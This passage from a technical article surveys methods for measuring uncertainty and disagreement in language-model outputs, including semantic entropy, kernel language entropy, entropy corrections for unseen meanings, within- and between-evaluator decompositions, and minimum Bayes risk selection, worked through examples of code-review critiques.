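| Method | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers |
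|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy in the answer | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The long answers are the closest of these to a written judgment. On them, the largest models (26 to 72 billion parameters) reached 0.76 with P(True), higher than with any method based on sampling. Farquhar and colleagues had noticed in 2024 that P(True) seemed to improve with model size. Asking a large current evaluator to assess its own judgment may therefore use less compute and work better than sampling ten judgments and clustering them.

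None of these scores is high enough to rely on. With errors limited to 20% of the answers given, ranking questions by semantic entropy allowed a system to answer 41% of all questions. The models were right 61% of the time, so a perfect ranking would have allowed it to answer roughly three quarters.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 uncertainty measures on four tasks, including long factual texts and summaries of supplied documents. No measure was reliable on all four, and the ranking on one task barely predicted the ranking on another. With one model, the best predictor of unsupported statements in texts based on supplied documents was the number of tokens in the response, with an AUROC of 0.75. The three models tested were small and old, so the exact ranking may not hold for newer ones. Length is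 still worth trying as a baseline for critiques, because it takes almost no computation to measure and longer critiques also tend to contain more invented problems.

Answers with low entropy can also be wrong, as when a model repeats one false answer. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), between 39% and 99% of false responses, depending on the dataset, had zero entropy.

The opposite failure may be more common with critiques. McCabe and colleagues point out that varied answers need not be wrong, because some questions have many acceptable answers. "What is wrong with this program?" often does. If a program has six bugs and six reviewers each describe a different one, the semantic entropy is at its maximum of $\ln 6$, even though every reviewer is right. High entropy is evidence of error only if the reviewers were answering a question with one correct answer, such as "Does this function accept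 an empty list?"

### Restoring degrees of difference

Clustering answers by meaning ignores how similar the different clusters are. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that semantic entropy separates "apple" from "Granny Smith" as completely as it separates "apple" from "house".

Suppose one reviewer says the function crashes on an empty list, a second says it crashes on an empty tuple, and a third says it crashes on an empty range. No review entails another, so there are three clusters and the entropy is $\ln 3$, or 1.10. In another group, one reviewer says the function crashes on an empty list, a second says the division truncates, and a third says the code is correct. The entropy is also 1.10, although the first group found nearly the same problem and the reviews in the second have little in common.

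The simplest remedy is to skip the clusters and average the dissimilarity of all the pairs:

$$U = 1 - \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} s(y_i, y_j)$$

If every pair has a similarity of 0.8 in the first group and 0.1 in the second, the average dissimilarities are 0.2 and 0.9. But two firm camps can have the same average as a general spread of opinion. If four reviews form two pairs, identical within each pair and unrelated across them, their average dissimilarity is 0.67. The average is also 0.67 if all four reviews have a similarity of one third to each other.

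Kernel language entropy, the measure that Nikitin and colleagues propose, does distinguish them. It starts from a kernel, here a symmetric matrix $K$ of similarities with no negative eigenvalues, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ then also add up to 1 and can take the place of cluster probabilities. The result is the von Neumann entropy, a quantity from quantum physics:

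$$H(K) = -\mathrm{Tr}(K \ln K) = -\sum_{i} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

For the five reviews, dividing the matrix of ones and zeros by 5 gives a kernel with eigenvalues 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0. The first three are the cluster shares, so the kernel language entropy is 0.95, the same as the semantic entropy. Nikitin and colleagues prove that a kernel with this property exists for any clustering, which makes semantic entropy a special case of their measure.

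Intermediate similarities spread the eigenvalues differently. Dividing each similarity matrix by the number of texts gives the following values for the examples above.

| Reviews | Semantic entropy | Average dissimilarity | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three similar complaints | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Three unrelated opinions | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.09 |
| Four in two firm camps | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
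| Four evenly spread | 1.39 | 0.67 | 1.24 |

(For the last row, semantic entropy assumes that a similarity of one third is too low for a match.)

Real comparisons don't always produce a valid kernel. If A matches B and B matches C but A does not match C, the matrix of ones and zeros has a negative eigenvalue, and the logarithm is undefined. Nikitin and colleagues avoid this by treating the texts as points in a network. An NLI model judges each pair in both directions, and each direction adds 1 to the strength of the link for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. With $W$ as the matrix of link strengths and $D$ as the diagonal matrix of their row sums, the "heat kernel" is

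$$K_t = e^{-t(D - W)}$$

which describes how heat would spread from each text to the others in a time $t$. Strongly linked texts end up with similar temperatures. The method then scales the kernel so that its diagonal adds up to 1. The choice of $t$ matters, because after a long time all connected texts have the same temperature and the entropy approaches zero.

Kernel language entropy usually beat semantic entropy in tests on 60 combinations of models and question sets. With Llama 2 70B, AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.84 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.87 on biomedical questions, but with Falcon 40B on Google searches it fell from 0.78 to 0.76. Kernel language entropy also scored higher in later tests by other groups, with 0.74 against 0.71 in Seifi and colleagues' experiments and 0.68 against 0.61 in Hoche and colleagues'. Its lead shrank to 0.03 when Hoche and colleagues used their better comparison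 function, which suggests that much of the kernel's advantage comes from tolerating bad matches.

Giving neutral pairs half credit would be a problem for critiques. A neutral pair in trivia is often two versions of one answer, such as a year and a full date, but in code review it is often two separate complaints. A and E neither entail nor contradict each other, so the measure would link them half as strongly as two paraphrases and count E's false complaint as partial agreement with A. A and D would get no link because they contradict each other. For critiques, the credit for neutral pairs should probably be close to zero.

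A kernel also doesn't identify groups of responses that share a meaning. Raveendran and colleagues note that it can show that responses are diverse without showing which meanings exist or which response represents each one. A programmer who wants to know how many reviewers mentioned the empty list still needs to cluster the responses.

### Soft clusters

Soft clustering keeps the groups but lets a text belong partly to several of them. Karimi and colleagues first form ordinary clusters from sentence embeddings. They then compute the cosine between each text's vector $v_i$ and the centre $c_k$ of every cluster, and convert the cosines into memberships that add up to 1:

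$$a_{ik} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + \cos(v_i, c_k)\bigr), \qquad m_{ik} = \frac{a_{ik}}{\sum_{l} a_{il}}$$

The entropy formula uses the average membership in each cluster instead of the cluster's share of the texts. In the paper's example, a model gives ten answers for the capital of Australia, nine of them "Sydney" and one "Canberra". Ordinary clusters would have shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of 0.47 on the paper's scale. With soft weights of 0.87 and 0.13, the score rises to 0.55.

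These weights require the vectors for the two cities to point in nearly opposite directions, which is unrealistic for a sentence encoder. If the vectors were at right angles, the formula would give weights of 0.63 and 0.37 and a score of 0.95, almost the same as for a five-to-five split. With the very similar vectors that Hoche and colleagues measured for contradictory answers, the score would be practically 1. The method can still rank answers well, and Karimi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.88 on trivia after adjusting the score for features such as the size and tightness of the largest cluster. But the unadjusted score depends more on whether there is a second cluster than on how many texts are in it.

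Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, derive partial memberships from a network of similarities, so the result doesn't depend on the order of the texts as greedy clustering does. They also replace Shannon's formula with Rényi entropy, which has an adjustable order $\alpha$:

$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\ln \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}$$

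For the cluster shares of the five reviews, an order of 0 gives $\ln 3$, or 1.10, which depends only on the number of meanings. As the order approaches 1, the result approaches Shannon's 0.95. An order of 2 gives 0.82, and a very high order approaches 0.51, which depends only on the share of the largest cluster. A low order therefore suits someone who doesn't want to miss a rare complaint, and a high order suits someone who wants to know how dominant the leading opinion is. Li and Du limit their method to short answers that make a single claim.

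### Meanings that the sample missed

All these scores come from a few samples, which usually makes disagreement look smaller than it is. If an evaluator has ten different complaints about a function and is equally likely to make each one, the true entropy is $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. Five samples can contain at most five of the complaints, so the estimate cannot exceed $\ln 5$, or about 1.61.

The classic correction, which *Complexity in animal communication* (2013) applies to animal calls, adds a term that depends on the number of observed categories $M$ and the number of samples $N$:

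$$H_{\text{corrected}} = H + \frac{M-1}{2N}$$

For the five reviews, this adds 2/10 and gives 1.15.

McCabe and colleagues take a better correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. It uses $f_1$, the number of clusters that contain only one text, called singletons. If many meanings have appeared only once, others probably haven't appeared at all. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next text will have a new meaning is $f_1/N$. In the example, D and E are singletons, so this estimate is 2/5, and the estimated coverage $\hat{C}$, the probability that the next text will have a meaning already seen, is 3/5.

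The Chao–Shen estimator uses the coverage in two ways:

$$\hat{H} = -\sum_{k} \frac{\hat{C}p_k \ln(\hat{C}p_k)}{1 - (1 - \hat{C}p_k)^N}$$

The correction first shrinks the shares from 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.36, 0.12 and 0.12, which leaves room for unseen meanings. It then divides each meaning's term in the entropy sum by the probability that a meaning that common would appear at least once in $N$ samples. This gives rare meanings more weight, to make up for equally rare ones that the sample missed. For the five reviews, the correction raises the entropy from 0.95 to 1.49.

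Good–Turing fails when every text is a singleton, because the estimated coverage is then zero. This can easily happen with critiques. In that case, McCabe and colleagues' "hybrid" version estimates the number of meanings from graded entailment scores instead. Otherwise, it uses the larger of the two estimates.

The correction was tested by estimating weighted entropy from ten samples, with the weighted entropy of 100 samples taken as the true value. The hybrid had the lowest error in all 20 combinations of five models and four datasets. On biomedical questions, where several answers can be correct, the mean squared error fell from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83. The correction also helped to identify wrong answers, but two estimates of the number of meanings did better, so a system that only needs to rank answers by how doubtful they are may not need entropy.

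*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) replaces the Good–Turing estimate of the probability of unseen meanings with a self-consistent one. Any assumed value for this probability can be used to calculate how much probability a sample of that size should miss, and the method searches for the value at which the two agree. In simulations with ten samples from 72 known distributions, it had the lowest average error whenever there were more categories than samples. A variant of it ranked third overall at identifying wrong model answers, with one other entropy-based method ahead of it. No estimator is unbiased in general, and those with little bias tend to vary more from one sample to the next.

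Clustering errors that split paraphrases have the opposite effect and raise the entropy. The two errors can't be relied on to cancel, because the corrections treat singletons as evidence of unseen meanings, and a missed match creates singletons. If the comparison function fails to match C with A and B, the cluster sizes become 2, 1, 1 and 1. The uncorrected entropy then rises from 0.95 to 1.33, and the Chao–Shen value from 1.49 to 2.28. With so few critiques, someone should read the singletons before applying any correction.

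## Telling one evaluator's uncertainty from disagreement between evaluators

A semantic entropy of 0 can mean that an evaluator keeps repeating one false complaint. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, measured this kind of repeated error on factual questions. They sampled answers from Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B and picked out the questions on which all of a model's answers had the same meaning. On Chinese questions, the repeated answer was wrong 44% of the time for Qwen and 23% for ERNIE. On English trivia, the figures were 25% and 14%.

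Ma and colleagues' remedy uses the model's logits, the raw scores for possible next tokens before they are converted into probabilities. The conversion loses information, since adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. They expect logits to be higher on subjects that appeared often in training, so they average the logits of the tokens the model generated. On questions whose answers all fall into a single cluster, semantic entropy is always 0, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Using the logits raised this modestly, to between 0.59 and 0.67. They acknowledge that ordinary training doesn't determine the overall level of the logits. Most users of commercial models also can't see the logits.

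Another remedy is to ask a different model. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, had two models write six programs each for a set of easy programming problems, and grouped the programs by their outputs on hidden tests. Among problems where at least three of the six programs were wrong, five or more programs made the same mistake in 31% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. In mixed sets with three programs from each model, the figure fell to 6%. Five matching programs in a mixed set must include some from both models, so the two models shared a consistent mistake in roughly 6% of cases.

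### Splitting the pooled entropy

Suppose that $M$ evaluators each review the same work several times, and that a comparison function sorts all the reviews into one shared set of clusters. Let $p_m(k)$ be the share of evaluator $m$'s reviews in cluster $k$. The pooled distribution is the average over evaluators:

$$\bar{p}(k) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(k)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one evaluator is from the pool:

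$$D(p_m \,\|\, \bar{p}) = \sum_k p_m(k) \ln \frac{p_m(k)}{\bar{p}(k)}$$

It is 0 if the two distributions are the same, and it grows as the evaluator puts more of its reviews in clusters that are rare in the pool. The average of these divergences over all the evaluators is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). Splitting the logarithm into two parts gives

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_m(k)\ln p_m(k) \;-\; \sum_k \Bigl[\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(k)\Bigr] \ln \bar{p}(k)$$

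The expression before the minus sign is the evaluators' average entropy with its sign reversed. The square bracket is $\bar{p}(k)$, so the rest is the entropy of the pool. Rearranging gives

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) + \mathrm{JSD}$$

The average entropy, or "within term", measures how much evaluators disagree with themselves, and the JSD, or "between term", measures how much they disagree with each other. In *CUSP*, Yu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) use this decomposition for models that answer questions about images. They note that the JSD is 0 only if all the models have the same distribution, and that it can't exceed the logarithm of the number of models or of clusters, whichever is smaller.

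The table applies the decomposition to two evaluators that review `average` many times.

| Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Within | Between | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "fails on an empty list" | Always "correct" | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Half "fails on an empty list", half "correct" | The same even split | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 80% "fails on an empty list", 20% "correct" | 20% and 80% | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
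| Always "the division truncates" | Always "the division truncates" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pooled entropy can't distinguish disagreement between two evaluators from uncertainty within each one. It is 0.69 nats when each evaluator is certain of a different meaning, and also when both are split evenly between the same two meanings. Sampling one evaluator repeatedly reveals the uncertainty in the second case, but only comparing the evaluators reveals the disagreement in the first.

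All 0.95 nats would count as disagreement between evaluators if five evaluators had each written one of the reviews A to E, and as one evaluator's uncertainty if a single evaluator had written all five.

Two reviews per evaluator are better than one but still misleading. Suppose two evaluators both split evenly, so the true between term is 0. With two reviews from each, one evaluator may happen to return "correct" twice and the other not at all. The estimated between term averages 0.19 over all possible sets of reviews. With ten reviews from each, it averages about 0.03.

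### Three versions of the measure

Wei and colleagues' "ensemble semantic entropy" is the entropy of the pool:

$$H_{\mathrm{ESE}} = -\sum_k \bar{p}(k)\ln \bar{p}(k)$$

They tested it on twelve programs per problem and measured its correlation with the share of hidden tests that the programs passed. A more negative correlation is better. Qwen3-8B alone reached −0.67, and GLM4-9B, a model from another company, reached −0.74 alone. Combining the two also gave −0.74, no better than GLM4-9B alone, so this pair is weak evidence for mixing models. Combining gpt-oss-20B with Qwen3-Coder-30B is better evidence, because the pair reached −0.71 while the two models alone reached −0.60 and −0.67. Pairs from the same family improved on the larger model by 0.03 at most, probably because related models make more of the same mistakes.

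"Collaborative entropy", which Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose in *CoE*, adds the two terms explicitly and allows each model a weight $w_m$:

$$U_{\mathrm{CoE}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) + \sum_m w_m\, D(p_m \,\|\, \bar{p})$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the weighted average of the models' distributions. With equal weights, the expression equals ensemble semantic entropy. The average KL divergence from the pool is the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the whole set, although Sun and colleagues present the asymmetry of the KL divergence as an advantage over Jensen–Shannon divergence. They compared the average KL divergence with a different quantity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each model and the pool.

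The experiment used 200 trivia questions. With two models, collaborative entropy had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.67 for the models' average semantic entropy. With three models, the AUROCs were 0.77 and 0.69. The higher AUROCs didn't lead to higher accuracy when the system withheld its most doubtful answers. With two models and 80% of the answers kept, accuracy was 59% with collaborative entropy and 63% with average semantic entropy. With three models, the two were equal. The paper describes average semantic entropy and its own within term as numerically the same but reports AUROCs for them that differ by up to 0.014, so the results are noisy or inconsistent.

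Perhaps more usefully, they observe that the two terms call for different responses. If each model's own judgments vary a lot, a clearer prompt or more samples may help. If each model is consistent but the models contradict each other, neither will help, and someone has to find out which model is right.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, do without clusters. They choose one model as the reference, whose answer the user wants to check. Let $r$ and $r'$ be two of its responses and $q$ a response from a model in the comparison set. With $s$ as the similarity of two texts, the terms are

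$$W = 1 - \mathbb{E}[s(r,r')], \qquad T = 1 - \mathbb{E}[s(r,q)], \qquad B = T - W = \mathbb{E}[s(r,r')] - \mathbb{E}[s(r,q)]$$

The between term $B$ is the similarity of the reference model's responses to each other minus their similarity to other models' responses. Suppose the similarity $s$ is 1 when two responses have the same meaning and 0 otherwise. Two evaluators that are certain of different meanings then have $W = 0$ and $B = 1$, while two that each split evenly between the same two meanings have $W = 0.5$ and $B = 0$.

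Unlike the JSD, this gap depends on which model is the reference, and it can be negative. Suppose 60% of the reference's reviews are "fails on an empty list" and 40% are "correct", while all of the other model's reviews are "fails on an empty list". The reference's similarity to itself is 0.52 and its similarity to the other model is 0.60, so the gap is −0.08. Reversing the roles gives a gap of 0.40. A reference makes sense for checking one model's answer, but the gap for a panel of equals should be an average over all its members.

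### Ten samples from one model or two from each of five

Hamidieh and colleagues used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Each model responded to 100 prompts from each of ten tasks. Seven of the tasks were question answering, and the other three were school arithmetic, translation and summarising. A sentence encoder measured similarity, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model marked the responses against reference answers. They compared the within term from ten responses by one model with the total from two responses by each of the five, so that both used the same number of samples. The table gives the AUROC for each task, averaged over the five models.

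| Task | Within term, ten from one | Total, two from each of five | Between term alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| German–English translation (WMT16) | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Google searches (NQ-open) | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
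| Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Questions about scientific papers (QASPER) | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

The total was better on every task, with a mean of 0.73 against 0.65. The between term alone averaged 0.59, so it can supplement the within term but not replace it. In a separate test on trivia, one sample from each of the five models did better than twenty samples from a single model, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93 against 0.71 to 0.84, depending on the single model used. Most of the benefit came from the first two or three models. The total also did better for two commercial models on short factual questions, with 0.70 against 0.59 for GPT-4o and 0.58 against 0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

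The gains were smaller when a system could withhold answers. With the most doubtful 20% withheld, using the total instead of the within term raised accuracy on the remaining answers in eight of the ten tasks and lowered it on arithmetic and common misconceptions. The largest gain was on multi-step questions, from 66.2% to 69.2%, and the average improvement was 0.7 percentage points. A summary measure covering every cut-off improved on all ten tasks.

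Hamidieh and colleagues then pooled the tasks and sorted the responses by the within term. When the within term was low, wrong responses had a clearly higher between term than right ones, even in the most consistent 5% of cases. When it was high, the difference faded because both right and wrong responses varied a lot. Some earlier systems consult a second model only if the first model's answers are inconsistent. This saves money but skips the cases where a second model is most informative.

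The two-sample design affects the split between the within and between terms. As printed, the formula for the within term also compares each response with itself, which always gives a similarity of 1. With two samples, half of the comparisons are of this kind, so the within term is half its proper size and the missing half is added to the between term. The total is calculated separately and doesn't depend on the split.

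### Where other models help less

Disagreement between models is less informative when a task has many good answers. Two accurate summaries of a news story can differ a lot, and on XSum the between term alone was close to chance. Across the tasks, the between term worked best where the models tended to get the same items right (a correlation of 0.72). Distance from the other models' responses is a sign of error if correct responses agree and incorrect ones scatter, but when each model succeeds on different items, a correct response may differ from all the others. Open-ended critiques are probably like the summaries, because two evaluators can each find a different real bug.

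Adding weaker models can also make the uncertainty estimate worse. Llama had the highest accuracy of the five on arithmetic, and adding the others lowered its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63. Llama accounted for most of the cases in which the total was worse than the within term.

Yu and colleagues tested newer models on 600 image questions with fixed options, using three models per group and ten samples per model. The total had the highest AUROC for small models (0.76) and for larger open ones (0.91). For commercial models, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the JSD was best, at 0.82. As groups of small models grew from two to eight, the total's AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.84, while the JSD's fell from 0.71 to 0.59. Perhaps a large group of weak models nearly always includes some that disagree, even on questions that the group as a whole gets right.

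### Strict and lenient judges

The experiments so far measured models answering questions or writing programs. Where researchers have split the disagreement among evaluators, they have mostly used numerical scores, for which variance takes the place of entropy:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \text{average variance within a judge} + \text{variance of the judges' means}$$

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) shows that the entropy and variance versions follow from one identity and differ only in the rule for scoring a prediction.

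*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for language models in the German public sector, ran a judge ten times on the same answers and also compared three judges. Scores from repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05, depending on the criterion, while scores from different judges had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.22. Averaging more runs of one judge would therefore reduce only the smaller source of variation. Noise between runs isn't always small, though. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small judges scored responses to 29 questions 50 times, and 45% of the variance in their scores was noise between runs.

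Judges' scores differ partly because some judges are stricter than others. In the *MÖVE* tests, one judge gave an average of 0.90 for faithfulness and another 0.82, and the gap was consistent across samples. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance in one benchmark's results to such fixed offsets. Averaging over many questions cancels out noise but not these offsets. Subtracting each judge's usual score from its ratings before comparing judges removes the offsets and leaves the disagreement about the particular piece of work.

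Written judgments can have similar offsets. An evaluator whose reviews always mention missing comments will seem to disagree with the others about every function. Sun and colleagues warn that differences in wordiness or formatting can also inflate the between term. It would be reasonable to correct for this by comparing how often a complaint appears in an evaluator's reviews of this function with how often it appears in its reviews of other functions, though this requires a record of earlier reviews.

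### "Aleatoric" and "epistemic"

Wei, Sun, Hamidieh and their colleagues all call the within term "aleatoric" and the between term "epistemic". Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance and remains however much we learn, like uncertainty about the next roll of a die. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it.

The labels come from a Bayesian argument. A learner considers many models that could explain the training data and weights each by its plausibility. If the plausible models make different predictions, more data might settle which is right. The argument depends on a set of models that represents the plausible alternatives, so Hamidieh and colleagues want a set that covers distinct but plausible answers, contains no near-copies, and weights each model by its credibility. They consider five similar-sized models from different companies a practical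 approximation. The gains were smaller when they used noisy copies of the reference model instead, which supports the rule against near-copies. But they say the five models probably have overlapping training data, and they concede that shared data or biases can make the between term too small.

Even with a good set of models, the within term reflects ignorance as well as chance, because a model that doesn't know the answer may guess differently each time, as Sun and colleagues point out. Farquhar and colleagues built semantic entropy to detect such guesses, so "aleatoric" is an odd name for what it measures.

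The between term doesn't capture all ignorance either. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) questions both measures and adding them up. One objection, which *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats, is that the epistemic term isn't at its maximum under complete ignorance. For example, when the two evaluators each split evenly, this may reflect complete ignorance about whether the function is correct, but their between term is 0.

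The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" can even swap. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) keeps the model fixed and rewrites an ambiguous question in several clearer ways. Disagreement between the versions counts as aleatoric, because the ambiguity is in the question, and the uncertainty that remains within each version counts as epistemic. The arithmetic is much the same, so the meaning of each term depends on what varies between the groups. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* explains that more context can also move uncertainty from one kind to the other. A and D may disagree only because nobody specified what `average` should do with an empty list, and one added line could settle that. "Within" and "between" are safer names, because they describe only where the variation appears.

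No choice of names helps when all the models share an error. Alamri and colleagues add a third term, "grounding", for the distance between the pool and the truth. If $p$ is the true distribution over answers, then

$$-\sum_k \bar{p}(k)\ln p(k) = D(\bar{p}\,\|\,p) + \mathrm{JSD} + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$$

The left side is the average surprise of the pool's answers, measured with the true probabilities. If every evaluator reports that the division truncates, but the true probability of that answer is 1%, the within and between terms are both 0 and the grounding term is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats.

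Calculating the grounding term requires the true answer, which is usually what the evaluators were supposed to supply. Agreement among different models makes a small grounding term more likely only to the extent that their errors are independent, which has to be measured. Sun and colleagues write "We are very sure" for the case where both other terms are low. This accurately describes the models' confidence, but checking whether they are right requires evidence from outside the panel, such as the result of running `average([1, 2])`.

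## Selecting the most central text by minimum Bayes risk

A system can use a disagreement score to warn users that the five reviews conflict, but many systems still have to return a single text. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) selection returns the review that agrees most, on average, with the others.

The name comes from decision theory, where the risk of a decision is its expected loss. Suppose that $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that $y$ is the ideal response to an input $x$, and that the utility $u(h, y)$ is the value of returning $h$ when $y$ is ideal. The decision with the lowest risk is the one with the highest expected utility:

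$$h^* = \arg\max_h \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, u(h, y)$$

Nobody knows the true $p$, and no computer can add up every possible text. The usual approximation assumes that a model's own distribution is a good substitute for the true one, as Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*. A system samples $N$ texts from the model and uses them twice, as candidates and as stand-ins for the ideal text:

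$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} u(y_i, y_j)$$

The algorithm compares every text with every other, averages each text's scores, and returns the text with the highest average. (Many papers also compare each text with itself. This adds the same amount to every total if $u(y,y)$ is constant, so the winner doesn't change.)

Vaibhava Goel and William Byrne applied the rule to speech recognition in 2000, and Shankar Kumar and Byrne applied it to machine translation in 2004. The reason for using a translation model's whole distribution was that it may represent the range of good translations well even if the single most probable output is poor. Neural translation models had the same problem, which revived interest in the method. Researchers now also apply it to evaluators. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection*, a 2025 paper, uses it to choose which passages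 of a translation to mark as errors.

### Majority votes and medoids

If the utility is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, a text's average score is the share of the other texts that match it. The highest-scoring text is then the most common answer, so majority voting is a special case of MBR selection, as Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk*.

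If the utility is a symmetric similarity, the winner is the medoid, the member of a set with the smallest total distance to the rest. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result about the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. There is only one way to move all the probability onto a single text, so the Wasserstein distance is then the average distance from the samples to that text. The MBR winner minimizes this average, so by this measure it is the single text that best represents the whole sample.

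The medoid doesn't depend on the order of the texts, unlike the greedy clusters of reviews A, B and C. The similarities are the same as before (0.82 for A and B and for B and C, 0.34 for A and C), and 0 for every pair that includes D or E. B's average similarity is therefore 0.41, while A's and C's are each 0.29, so B is the medoid in any order.

### A vague text between two camps

Suppose two reviews say a function is correct, two say it isn't, and a fifth says it "may need attention in some situations". Two reviews that agree have a similarity of 0.9, and two that contradict each other have a similarity of 0.1. The vague review has a similarity of 0.6 to each of the others because it contradicts none of them.

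| Review | Similarity to the other four | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Each "correct" | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.425 |
| Each "not correct" | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.425 |
| Vague | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.600 |

The vague review wins easily, although no other evaluator shares its position. It still leads by 0.60 to 0.52 when there are three reviews for "correct" and two against. A review for "correct" wins only once there are five of them against two.

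One remedy is to cluster the reviews first and then take the centre of the largest cluster. If a match requires a similarity of at least 0.7, the five reviews form clusters of two, two and one. The two larger clusters tie, which matches the actual split among the reviewers, and a third review for "correct" would break the tie. But at a threshold of 0.5, the vague review matches both sides, and if a greedy pass starts with it, all five reviews end up in one cluster with the vague one at its centre.

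*Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives a realistic example. The prompt told a customer-service model to answer a complaint about a router with either repair steps or a draft email asking for a replacement, but not both. Standard MBR selected the only one of six candidates that mixed the two.

They also tested how much texts of different kinds affect the choice. For 3,000 prompts, a model wrote 25 responses in each of several styles, such as a paragraph, a list and a table. Using the neural text-similarity measures BERTScore and BLEURT as the utility, the MBR winner was also the most central text within its own style in 36% and 48% of cases, respectively. A random choice would be the most central in 4% of cases. The test shows that texts in other styles often change the winner. It doesn't show that the winner is usually vague, because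 none of the responses was a deliberate compromise.

Clustering first, with an encoder trained to recognise these styles, raised the two figures by an average of 37 and 28 percentage points. The benefit on ordinary requests is less clear. On the 80 opening questions of MT-Bench, a test of how well models follow instructions, clustering raised the win rate against GPT-4o from 76.3% to 80%, a difference of three questions. Ignoring similarities below a threshold raised it to 90%, but slightly lowered the win rate on the follow-up questions.

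A text between two camps can also be the best one. "Correct, unless a caller can pass an empty list" would sit between reviews A and D from the first example and be more useful than either. Clustering first would probably discard it as a cluster of one. Similarity scores alone can't distinguish a precise condition from an evasive remark, so a person or a model has to read the text.

### Embedding-Based Agreement

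Ontalvilla and colleagues tested the cluster-first approach on a larger scale. Their method, Embedding-Based Agreement, repeatedly merges the closest clusters of vectors. It uses the silhouette score, which is high when texts are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other one, to choose the number of clusters. It then selects the text nearest the centre of the largest cluster.

They compared it with two other selectors. Self-certainty picks the text whose words the model was most certain about, and universal self-consistency prompts a model to pick the most consistent text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for code and mathematics, and the word overlap with a reference (ROUGE-1) for news summaries. Each selector chose from 256 samples, except where that many did not fit in the model's context for universal self-consistency. In those cases, the number in brackets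 is the most samples that fit.

| Task and model | Random choice | Embedding-Based Agreement | Self-certainty | Universal self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Llama 3.1-8B | 66.0 | 70.1 | 67.7 | 67.5 (128) |
| Code, Qwen3-8B | 83.5 | 88.1 | 84.7 | 84.0 (64) |
| Mathematics, Llama | 52.8 | 63.9 | 51.7 | 60.0 (16) |
| Mathematics, Qwen | 84.5 | 89.9 | 86.9 | 88.3 (8) |
| Summaries, Llama | 29.2 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 28.6 |
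| Summaries, Qwen | 27.8 | 28.2 | 27.7 | 27.7 |

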